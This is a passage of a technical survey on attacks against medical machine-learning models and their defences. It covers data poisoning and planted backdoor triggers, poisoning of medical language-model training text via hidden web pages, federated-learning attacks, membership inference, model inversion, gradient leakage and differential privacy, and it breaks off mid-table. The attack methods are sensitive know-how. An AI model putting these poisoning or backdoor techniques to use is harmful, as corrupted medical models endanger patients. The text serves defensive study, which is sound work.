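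In an early healthcare study, *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues developed an attack that works with many kinds of model and tested it with six learning algorithms on five medical datasets. The attack could cause arbitrary errors or make a chosen diagnosis more likely, whether the dataset was fixed or kept growing. It could work with only summary statistics of the training data, and sometimes with no access to the data, though it was then less effective.

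In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) considered an attacker who can read all the records in a hospital's data centre but can alter only those from certain vulnerable devices. They proved that support vector machines and similar linear classifiers withstand less tampering than is possible for a linear classifier. Such classifiers penalise a record more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so one extreme record can strongly affect the result. Park and colleagues proposed a classifier that counts errors instead and must also satisfy a majority constraint. It was more resilient in their tests on heart rhythm data.

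Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. The models were LASSO and ridge regression, two forms of linear regression that discourage large weights. The table shows how much the predicted doses changed when false records made up 20% of the training data.

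| Share of patients | Smallest change in dose, LASSO | Smallest change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

For half the patients, the LASSO dose changed by at least 139%, so it more than doubled unless the model predicted an impossible negative dose. With 8% false records, the dose for half the patients changed by at least 75%. The paper's text describes some of these figures as averages, but its table lists them as quantiles.

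The researchers divided 1,400 records equally among training, validation and testing, so a 20% share meant adding about 117 false records to 467 genuine ones. Reaching that share seems unrealistic at a large hospital with many more records. The attacker didn't need the genuine records, since attacks computed from a similar set of warfarin patients did at least as much damage. Doctors check how quickly a patient's blood clots and adjust the dose, so they would have a chance to notice the error.

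### Planted triggers

An attacker can instead create a backdoor, which makes a model err only when its input contains a particular pattern. To attack a heart monitor, they might add a small ripple to some training traces that show atrial fibrillation and label them "normal". The retrained model would still recognise atrial fibrillation in ordinary traces, but would miss it whenever the ripple appeared.

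According to *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for forecasting models, most research on triggers in time series has dealt with classifiers, including ones for physiological and activity signals. More recent attacks target forecasting, which is also what a glucose predictor does. One, BackTime, requires control of only the dataset and adapts the trigger to each recording. Another, BadTime, requires control of the whole training process, which an outsider is less likely to have.

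An attacker may need far fewer false records to plant a trigger in a model than to reduce its overall accuracy. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of the size of its dataset, with success rates above 60%. In one of their scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to the million that a hospital uses to retrain a pneumonia detector. The detector then misses the disease in certain groups of patients, and staff may mistake the pattern for an existing inequality in care.

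One possible reason is that genuine records don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model to ignore it. In the insulin example, by contrast, 100 genuine records for small meals outweigh one false record. Abtahi and colleagues cite a result that the number of false samples matters more than their share of the data, but it concerns documents in the training data of language models and may not carry over to models of heartbeats or glucose. The scenarios are hypothetical, and so are the estimates of how many months an attack would go unnoticed.

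### Poisoned medical text

Medical language models learn partly from web pages, which anyone can publish. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a study in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. Attackers could hide fake articles in a page's code, where visitors wouldn't see them but a program gathering training text would collect them.

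Common medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, so the researchers checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. NYU Langone doesn't give the share of correct answers the check flagged by mistake, which would determine how useful the check is when most answers are correct. The method also needs an independent source of facts. For a glucose reading, that would have to be another measurement, such as a finger-prick test.

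### Hospitals that train together

In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of patient records. A server usually averages the updates. If four hospitals propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 to the same weight, and the last comes from poisoned data, the average is 13.25 but the median is 1.05. Using the median therefore removes most of the poisoned update's effect.

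Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tested both rules, averaging and the median, on a model that turns magnetic resonance images of the brain into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres trained the model and a fifth supplied test data, with 102 patients in total. The researchers blended 10, 50 or 100% random noise into one centre's images. Strong noise made the shared model useless when averaging was used. The median restored performance almost completely in most cases, but the model still did markedly worse with some combinations of centres.

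The median's advantage was less consistent when the noise was weak. Raggio and colleagues suggest that slight noise may look like the ordinary differences between centres, which use different scanners and settings. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* also warns that natural differences between sites make malicious behaviour harder to detect. The experiment used random noise, so an attacker who calculated the changes instead might do more damage without standing out.

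Researchers disagree about how much joint training helps an attacker. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites work in which averaging diluted mislabelled data enough to make the attack largely ineffective. But Raggio and colleagues cite an earlier attack, not specific to medicine, in which a single compromised participant planted a trigger in one round by manipulating its update directly. Dilution may protect against a hospital with some bad data, but it protects less against one that deliberately sends a harmful update.

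### Tracing and testing new data

A provenance record lists which device produced a reading, when, and who or what assigned the label. If a manufacturer later learns that a type of sensor was vulnerable, it can find and remove that sensor's readings, then retrain the model. If it also stores the authentication tag with each reading, it can detect later changes to the reading. However, a reading can be false even when its provenance record is correct. In the scenario with scripted patients, every false history comes from a real appointment. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law could even protect such attackers, because it restricts comparing patients' records in ways that might expose them.

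Manufacturers can also hold back a new version until it passes a test on clean data that an attacker couldn't have altered. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues propose a similar countermeasure, which tracks measures of accuracy and looks for unexpected changes. These checks can catch a general decline, but a clean test set contains no triggers, so a model with a backdoor will pass. As with the suppressed low-glucose alarms described earlier, a targeted attack can also leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, especially if it affects only a small group of patients.

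An attacker can also spread the damage over many updates. Jagielski and colleagues cite "boiling frog" attacks, which slightly shift a detector's model of normal data each time it is retrained. A manufacturer that compares each version only with the previous one may accept every version. Comparing each version with the first approved one as well would reveal the accumulated change, provided the test covers the affected patients.

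Jagielski and colleagues also cite a method that trains many small models on data from different periods and compares them. An attack that lasted a week should affect only that week's model. The method assumes that the attacker controls the data for a limited time, so it offers little protection against a compromised sensor that has sent false readings from the start.

### Robust fitting

Robust fitting is designed to limit the influence of false records on the trained model. Jagielski and colleagues propose TRIM, which fits a regression model to a random subset of the records, calculates the residual of every record, and refits the model to the records with the smallest residuals. It repeats the last two steps until the loss stops falling.

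In the insulin example, TRIM would keep 10 of the 11 records. Even if the first 10 it fits include the false record, that record's residual is at least 5.9 units, while no genuine record has a residual above 3.2 units. TRIM would then drop the false record and recover the original line at the next fit.

In the experiments, models trained with TRIM had an average squared error at most 1% higher than that of unpoisoned models. Older methods did much worse. In a test on house prices, Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model. RONI, which rejects a record if adding it makes the model perform worse on a small validation set, had an error 18% higher than the undefended model's because each false record did too little damage on its own to stand out.

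TRIM requires the number of false records as an input, which a manufacturer can only guess. If the guess is too low, some false records remain, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine ones. The tests of TRIM used attacks designed to damage ordinary regression and did not include an adaptive attacker who chose records that TRIM would keep.

### Rare patients who look like false data

The main objection to removing unusual records is that some come from unusual patients. A patient who responds very weakly to insulin might really need 10 units for a small meal. TRIM would discard that record just as it discarded the attacker's, and the model would keep recommending 1 unit. The median has the same drawback in joint training. If the fourth hospital's update were 3 instead of 50 because that hospital treats different patients, the median would still be 1.05.

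The guarantee for TRIM allows for this loss. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones, n. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, which it doesn't always do, the model fits at least (1 − α)n genuine records well. With α = 0.2, its average squared error on those records is at most 1.25 times the original training loss. But the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 20% of genuine records, which could include those of all the patients with rare conditions.

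Average error can hide the problem because rare patients contribute little to it. In one test on house prices, TRIM's error was 6.4% lower than that of the model trained on clean data, possibly because TRIM also removed genuine records of unusual houses. That would help predict typical prices, but in medicine it would mean a model that works better for most patients because it was trained without the unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues don't report errors separately for patients with unusual doses.

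A manufacturer could set unusual records aside for review instead of deleting them. A second measurement from an independent device, or a doctor who knows the patient, could confirm that a reading is genuine. The manufacturer could then keep confirmed records even if they fit the model badly, and test each new version of the model separately on patients with rare conditions. However, review takes time, and an attacker could submit more suspicious records than reviewers can check. Review also works poorly for old sensor data, because nobody can measure a patient's glucose for a day that has passed.

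## What a model reveals about the patients in its training data

Anyone who can use a trained model may learn something about the patients whose records it was trained on. The most studied attack of this kind is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

### Why training records stand out

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the training records, so the model usually predicts these better than new ones. If the difference is large, the model is overfitted, meaning it has learned details of individual patients as well as general patterns. Its predictions for those patients tend to be more confident than for new ones.

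In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a Google service to train a model on 10,000 hospital stays in Texas. The model predicted a patient's main procedure with 66% accuracy on its training records and 51% on others. An attacker could guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model's prediction was correct, and that it wasn't otherwise. If half the records tested were in the training data, these guesses would be right 57.5% of the time, slightly better than random guessing.

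The size of the gap matters especially in medicine. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites work by Yeom and colleagues linking the gap to the attacker's advantage, and warns that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise their patients.

### Shadow models

An attacker can do better by learning what a model's answers look like for records it has and hasn't seen. The attacker doesn't know which records trained the target model, so Shokri and colleagues used substitutes called shadow models:

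1. The attacker collects or generates records similar to the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different parts of them, with the same service or type of model as the target.
3. Each shadow model then processes its own training records, whose outputs the attacker labels "in", and an equal number of other records, labelled "out".
4. A further model, the attack model, learns to tell the two kinds of output apart.
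5. The attacker submits the patient's record to the target and passes the output to the attack model.

The attack on the Texas data worked with ten shadow models. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack identified as members were members, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For over 20 procedures, the figure was above 85%.

The attacker doesn't necessarily need real patient data. In a test on shopping records, the attack's precision was 93.5% when the shadow models were trained on real data and 89.6% when they were trained on artificial records, which the researchers generated by querying the target model an average of 156 times per record. With artificial records, however, the attack found only about half of the members of the training set. *ML-Leaks* (2018) later simplified the attack by using a single shadow model.

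### The likelihood-ratio test

High confidence alone is weak evidence of membership, because some patients are easy to diagnose whether or not the model has seen them. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore compare how confident a model would be about a given record if it had trained on that record and if it had not. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, estimates this by training many shadow models, half with the record and half without it.

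Let p be a model's confidence in the correct label. LiRA first converts it to

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

because these values roughly follow a normal curve. From the shadow models, the attacker calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ, separately for models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). The test statistic is

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here φ_obs is the value from the target model, and N is the height of the normal curve at that value. If Λ exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

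In an invented example, the target model gives two patients the correct diagnosis with 95% confidence, so φ_obs is 2.94 for both.

| Patient | μ_in | μ_out | σ (both) | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Unusual | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 76 |

The target model's 95% confidence is almost no evidence that it trained on the typical patient's record, but it is strong evidence for the unusual patient, because models trained without that patient's record average only about 50% confidence. Patients with rare conditions are therefore the most exposed if the manufacturer keeps their records, which a robust training method may discard as suspicious.

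### Why false positives matter most

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone's privacy.

The researchers therefore measure how many members an attack identifies while mislabeling very few non-members as members, for example 0.1% of them. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

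| Attack | Accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models of Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The three attacks differ little in accuracy, but LiRA finds 28 times as many members as the older shadow-model attack. The loss threshold did worse than guessing even on the images it ranked most likely to be members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members.

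Members are also rarer in practice than in most experiments, which use equal numbers of members and non-members. Precision falls when true cases are rare, as it does for attack detectors. The next table applies Bayes' rule to an attack with 70% precision in a balanced test and to the LiRA result above.

| Share of candidates who are members | Attack with 70% precision in a balanced test | LiRA on CIFAR-10 |
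|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99% |
| 10% | 21% | 90% |
| 1% | 2% | 46% |

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests overstated LiRA's success. Those tests often used overconfident target models and set the threshold for membership using the target's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They gave their attacker 256 shadow models and data from the same source as the target's, but trained the target with standard methods against overfitting and set the threshold from the shadow models alone. LiRA became much weaker, and its precision often dropped substantially when at most 10% of candidates were members.

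The records marked as most vulnerable changed considerably from one training run to the next, so an attacker couldn't rely on a single result. These tests used images and shopping records, and overfitting may be harder to prevent with a small hospital dataset.

### When membership discloses a diagnosis

Finding out that a person's data were used to train a model can reveal their diagnosis if everyone in the training data has the same condition. Suppose a company trains a model to predict relapses from the smartwatch data of people in addiction treatment. If an employer has a worker's watch data from a wellness programme and finds that the model was trained on that worker, the employer learns that the worker was in treatment, even if the watch data show no sign of addiction.

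The Texas experiment is different because each record already contains the diagnosis. An attacker who can submit the complete record learns little from the attack except that the patient was in the dataset.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that the danger of these attacks is exaggerated. In their view, a patient can plausibly deny membership unless the training data cover the whole population, since someone else may share the characteristics the attacker knows. If the data do cover everyone, membership is obvious and the attack reveals nothing new. They also require an attack to reach at least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members, a standard that the LiRA result in the table doesn't meet.

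This argument is convincing for a record with only an age, a sex and a postcode, but less so for an hour of heartbeats, which another person is unlikely to match. An employer or insurer may also act on a suspicion, so an attack that raises the probability that someone was in addiction treatment from 10% to 90% can harm that person without establishing it for certain.

Jebreel and colleagues also consider an attack infeasible if it takes as much computation as training the target model. That rules out LiRA against a very large model, but many sensor models are small. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one of their image models, so training 256 of them would take about 26 hours.

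### Tests on heart signals and health records

Some developers now train a general model, called an encoder, on many unlabelled recordings, and others reuse it for their own tasks. An encoder turns each stretch of signal into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested whether such models reveal whose ECG recordings they were trained on.

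The tests covered three kinds of access. A scores-only attacker sees one number for each 10-second window, such as how well the model fills in a hidden part of the trace. A learned attacker trains a small network on summaries of these scores. An attacker with access to the embeddings measures how close they lie to those of known members. The table shows the share of members found at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. SimCLR learns to give two distorted copies of the same window similar embeddings, and MAE-CNN learns to fill in hidden parts of a window.

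| Training data | Encoder | Scores only | Learned attacker | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable recordings (BUTQDB) | SimCLR | 80.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Wearable recordings (BUTQDB) | MAE-CNN | 66.7% | 33.3% | 57.1% |
| Heart failure patients (CHFDB) | SimCLR | 25.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Heart failure patients (CHFDB) | MAE-CNN | 60.0% | 37.5% | 42.9% |
| Patients with high blood pressure (SHAREE) | SimCLR | 13.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
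| Patients with high blood pressure (SHAREE) | MAE-CNN | 0% | 22.1% | 14.5% |

The high figures for the first two datasets rest on very few people. Values such as 37.5% and 42.9% suggest tests with about eight and seven members. With equally few non-members, wrongly labeling one of them as a member would put the false positive rate above 12%, so such a test can't confirm a rate of 1%. Almost all of the paper's "advantage" scores subtract exactly 1%, which suggests that they use the intended false positive rate instead of a measured one.

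The non-members also came from other datasets, with different recorders and patients. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may partly recognise the dataset rather than the person. This is especially likely for the embedding attack, because it compares each patient with other members. A patient from the same clinic who wasn't in the training data might look just as close to those members. Recognising the clinic can still be harmful if the clinic treats only heart failure, but it isn't evidence that the model memorised an individual.

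The two stronger attacks are also limited because they need data from patients whom the attacker already knows to be in the training data. A hospital employee might have this, but an ordinary user of the model wouldn't.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, found much weaker signs of membership in EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's record as a series of medical codes. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The attacker could submit up to 1,024 elements of a patient's record and see the probabilities the model assigned to each one. Scores for 10,000 records showed no statistically significant difference between those in the training data and those outside it.

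This is reassuring for the typical patient, but Carlini and colleagues point out that comparing averages can miss a few highly exposed people. The test is more convincing than the one on heartbeats because the members and non-members came from the same collection.

### Inferring genes from a warfarin dose

Model inversion tries to recover an unknown part of a patient's data from a model's output. The standard medical example is the 2014 study *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* by Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues. It concerns a linear model that calculates a dose of warfarin from characteristics such as age, height, weight and race, and from variants of two genes. The attacker has the model and knows the patient's background and effective dose, but not the gene variants.

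There are only a few possible variants, so the attacker can try them all. For each variant g, the attacker calculates

score(g) = P(g) × P(actual dose | dose the model predicts for g)

The first factor is how common the variant is, and the second is how well it explains the dose. In this invented example, the patient takes 18 milligrams a week and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 milligrams.

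| Variant of VKORC1 | Share of population | Predicted weekly dose | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 35% | 42 mg | 2% |
| A/G | 50% | 32 mg | 42% |
| A/A | 15% | 20 mg | 56% |

The low dose makes the rarest variant the most likely one. In the real experiment, inversion was up to 22% more accurate than guessing from how common the variants were, and only about 5% less accurate than models trained specifically to predict the genes.

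Most of this success came from a medical relationship that applies to everyone who takes warfarin, so a patient who refused to take part in the study would be almost as exposed as one who agreed. Shokri and colleagues argue that no developer can prevent such inferences and still have a useful model, because the model works by capturing these relationships.

But Fredrikson and colleagues also found that inversion was about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. That difference is a better measure of what patients risked by contributing their records than the full 22%, which is what the attacker gained by having the model at all. Both gains require the patient's actual dose, which an outsider would have to get from a pharmacy record or the patient's home.

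### Hidden diagnoses in health records

Tonekaboni and colleagues encountered the same problem when they removed codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis from patients' records and asked EHRMamba2 to continue the records. They counted a diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The counts below are based on reading the paper's "positive prediction count" as including only correct predictions, because that reading fits its precision figures.

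| What the attacker supplies | Mental illness: correct predictions | Precision | Substance abuse: correct predictions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic data only | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| First 10 codes | 8 | 89% | 49 | 47% |
| First 20 codes | 11 | 73% | 41 | 59% |
| First 50 codes | 202 | 72% | 162 | 58% |

About 6 to 7% of patients had a diagnosis in each category, so the predictions were far better than chance. But an attacker who has 50 codes from someone's medical record has already breached their privacy, and even with that many codes, the model identified only 11% of the patients with mental illness and 8% of those with substance abuse.

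Some predictions were sound medical inferences. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. In another case, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old when its input contained little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit.

To tell memorisation from general knowledge, the researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction disappeared. This is only a rough test because the risk of many diseases changes with age. A stronger test would compare the model with a copy trained without that patient, as LiRA does, but that requires training more models.

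### Properties of patients and datasets

In a property inference attack, the attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole, such as what share of a hospital's patients have HIV. The attacker trains one set of shadow models on data with the property and another on data without it, then learns to tell the two sets apart by their weights. This normally requires white-box access to the target model. The attack can embarrass a hospital or reveal information about its business, but it doesn't identify a patient unless the group of patients is very small.

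Researchers also use the term for inferring a trait of one patient. In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) studied a network that detects COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. The network doesn't receive the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, but its hidden layers may still encode them. The researchers trained attackers to predict these traits from either the original measurements or a hidden layer. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

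| Trait | From the original measurements | From the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Over or under 64 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Sex | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| White or non-white | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Body measurements can therefore still reveal personal information after names and demographic data are removed. The hidden layer revealed less than the measurements did, so the attack matters mainly when an outsider can see the hidden layer's output but not the measurements. This could happen if a device runs the first layers and sends their output to a cloud server. Someone who can see only the final COVID-19 result has much less information to use.

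### Recovering inputs from shared updates

When hospitals train a model together by federated learning, the server distributes the current weights w, and each hospital k calculates from its own patients how the weights should change. In the simplest version, it sends the gradient g_k, and the server computes

new weights = w − η × sum over k of (n_k / n) × g_k

Here n_k is the number of patients at hospital k, n is the total, and η is the step size. The records stay in the hospital, but the gradient is computed from them, and someone who sees the gradient can sometimes work back to the records.

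The simplest case is a unit in the network's first layer, which multiplies each input x_j by a weight w_j and adds a constant b. If the hospital trains on one patient, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w_j = d × x_j and ∂L/∂b = d

where d is how strongly the loss L depends on the unit's output. Dividing the first by the second gives x_j exactly, as long as d isn't zero. Suppose the patient has a heart rate of 72 and a glucose level of 190, and d is 0.02. The hospital sends 1.44 and 3.8 for the two weights and 0.02 for the constant, and the attacker recovers 72 and 190 by division.

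With 32 patients in the calculation, the same division gives only a weighted average of their values. It can still recover one patient's data if the unit responds to that patient alone. A dishonest server can make this more likely by sending out specially designed weights, but it is then interfering with the training as well as observing it.

For other networks, the attacker can search for the input. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han start with random data x′ and a random label y′, and adjust both to minimise

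‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

Invented data that produce nearly the same gradient as the real data often look like the real data. Matching gradients in this way recovered recognisable images from small batches.

Hospitals usually train on larger batches and take several steps before sharing an update, both of which make it harder to reconstruct patient data from that update. In a study of medical imaging, *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh and colleagues found the published attacks impractical when hospitals also update the running averages that many networks use to scale their data, but they then built a new attack that works in this situation. The finding that attacks are impractical may therefore not apply to later ones.

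The attacker must also see one hospital's update. The server can see it, and so can someone listening to an unprotected connection. Secure aggregation would remove this access by showing the server only the combined update. *A Survey of Machine and Deep Learning Methods for Privacy Protection* (Rodríguez, Otero and Canal, 2023) cites a review that describes inference attacks as the most serious threat to privacy in federated learning.

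### Identifying people by their body signals

Sensor data are harder to anonymise than a table of diagnoses because the signal itself can identify the person. The shape of a person's heartbeat is stable enough that the Nymi Band used it in place of a password. Pulse waves and gait differ between people too. The Siamese network that Xin and colleagues built to detect forged data works only because segments of pulse or motion data show whether they come from the same person. Someone could use a similar network to link an anonymous recording to a named one.

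Na, Yang and colleagues tested such a link on movement data in a 2018 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They used a US health survey in which people wore a motion sensor for a week. The survey had removed names and locations, and the researchers reduced the data further to 20-minute totals. They then used a random forest to match these totals, together with demographic data, to each person's record number. In the 2003–2004 survey, it correctly matched 4,478 of 4,720 adults (94.9%) and 2,120 of 2,427 children (87.4%).

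A real attacker would face a harder task. Everyone in the experiment had a matching record, both records came from the same week, and demographic data narrowed the possible matches. An employer or app company might have its own recordings with names attached, but people's routines change over months, and many of the people it recorded wouldn't be in the anonymous dataset.

Once someone has linked a recording to a name, the recording may reveal more than its owner agreed to share. Schalkamp and colleagues (2023) analysed a week of wrist movement data from more than 100,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. People who later developed Parkinson's disease were already moving less several years before their diagnosis. Predictions from such data are uncertain for any one person, but someone who shares a step count for cheaper insurance probably doesn't expect it to contain early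 signs of a brain disease.

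## Limiting what a model reveals

A model leaks information about a patient if its weights or answers would have been noticeably different without that patient's record. Training with differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on this difference. Other defences hide the readings, the training updates or part of the output from an attacker.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, give the standard definition, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A training procedure M that makes random choices is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

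P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of models that training might produce. Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose a clinic asks patients whether they have ever injected drugs. Each patient secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to choose "yes" or "no" at random. A patient who has injected drugs has a 75% chance of saying "yes", and one who hasn't has a 25% chance. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. The clinic can still estimate how common drug use is, because it knows that about half the answers are random.

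The parameter δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that publishes each patient's record with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition even when ε is zero. With N patients, it publishes Nδ records on average, so developers usually choose δ below 1/N.

The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows or computes, even with white-box access to the model. But it doesn't prevent inferences from relationships that apply to everyone, such as the one between genes and warfarin dose.

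### The bound on membership inference

The same inequality limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that lead the attacker to answer "member" for a patient's record. If the record was in the data, the probability of this answer is P(M(D) ∈ S), which is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is P(M(D′) ∈ S), the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition gives

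TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues credit this result to Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman in *That which we call private* (2019). The table shows what the result means when δ is close to zero. The last column uses Bayes' rule, by which the odds of membership can grow by a factor of at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives | Highest certainty about one patient if 10% of candidates are members |
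|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit | 99.7% |

At ε = 8 the inequality gives 298%, which is above 100% and therefore no limit. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that the definition also sets a minimum for the opposite error, in which the attacker overlooks a member. At ε = 8, that minimum is only 0.03% of members.

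The inequality can also show that a model is less private than its maker claims. In the photograph experiment described earlier, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 84. A training procedure that allows this can't have an ε below ln 84, or about 4.4, if δ is negligible.

### Why a large epsilon may still help

Companies often use an ε of 7 or more. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at that level, yet known attacks often fail. Lowy and colleagues explain that the guarantee must hold for the worst possible dataset, against an attacker who already knows every record except one. A real attacker may know only that a hospital drew its training data from a certain pool of patients. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records helps hide the target's influence on the model.

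For some simulated populations, an ε of 7.5 protected against this less informed attacker as well as an ε of 0.1 protects against the worst-case one. The attacker could be right at most 52.5% of the time when half the candidates were members. The result applies to a procedure that picks one option from a list, not to training a neural network. Protection was also weaker when the data contained outliers, so patients with rare conditions may benefit least.

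Erlingsson and colleagues compared the guarantee of differential privacy with the results of an attack on a model trained on shopping records. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 5.6% of the training set's members at ε = 1 and 7.8% at ε = 10. The guarantee allows up to 13.6% at ε = 1 and sets no limit at ε = 10. However, the attack was a simple one based on the model's loss, and a stronger one might have found more. *Stolen Memories* (2019), which tested a white-box attack on several datasets, warns against taking the practical benefit of a large ε for granted.

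### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training. If each patient contributes one record, a training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch of about B patients and calculates a separate gradient for each.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
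3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to the total for every weight, and divides by B.
4. It updates the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total. Training has to stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, write the clipping and noise as

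noisy gradient = (1/B) × [sum over i of gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²)]

where gᵢ is the gradient from record i. Suppose C and σ are both 1. A patient whose gradient has a length of 10 contributes only a tenth of it. For each weight, the noise is typically as large as the most that any one patient can add, so it obscures individuals. If 1,000 patients all pull a weight in the same direction, the noise hardly affects the result.

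The running total of privacy loss depends on how the developer calculates it. Adding up the loss from every step is safe but greatly overstates the total. In the shopping experiment, the same model had an ε of 8,421 by simple addition and 10 by a more precise method, both with δ = 10⁻⁵. Values of ε from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them in similar ways.

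Retraining on the same records also adds to the total ε. A manufacturer that releases a new version every month, each with an ε of 1, can guarantee only an ε of 12 for the year if the values are simply added.

### Protecting a patient instead of a reading

Sensor data complicate differential privacy because one patient may contribute thousands of records. If training guarantees ε for each record, a patient with k records is guaranteed only kε. A glucose monitor that measures every five minutes produces 4,032 readings in two weeks, so even an ε of 0.01 per reading becomes about 40 for the patient, which is no protection in practice.

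Wang and colleagues attacked ECG encoders by combining the evidence from all of a person's 10-second windows. They argue that membership inference makes little sense for single windows. Their windows start every five seconds, so an hour of ECG from one patient yields 719 overlapping records.

To protect the patient, the program has to pick patients instead of readings at each step, combine all of a patient's readings into one gradient, and clip that gradient. The noise then hides everything the patient contributed. But a study in which 15 people record a million readings then has only 15 units to learn from, and the noise may obscure what they have in common. A developer can also limit how many readings each patient contributes, which keeps k small but discards data.

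### Accuracy and attacks in medical models

In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained models on three image collections with different values of ε. In the table, the classification scores are correlations between predicted and true classes, where guessing would score 0%. The outlining scores measure overlap with the correct outline.

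| Task | Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε ≥ 10⁹ | No privacy noise |
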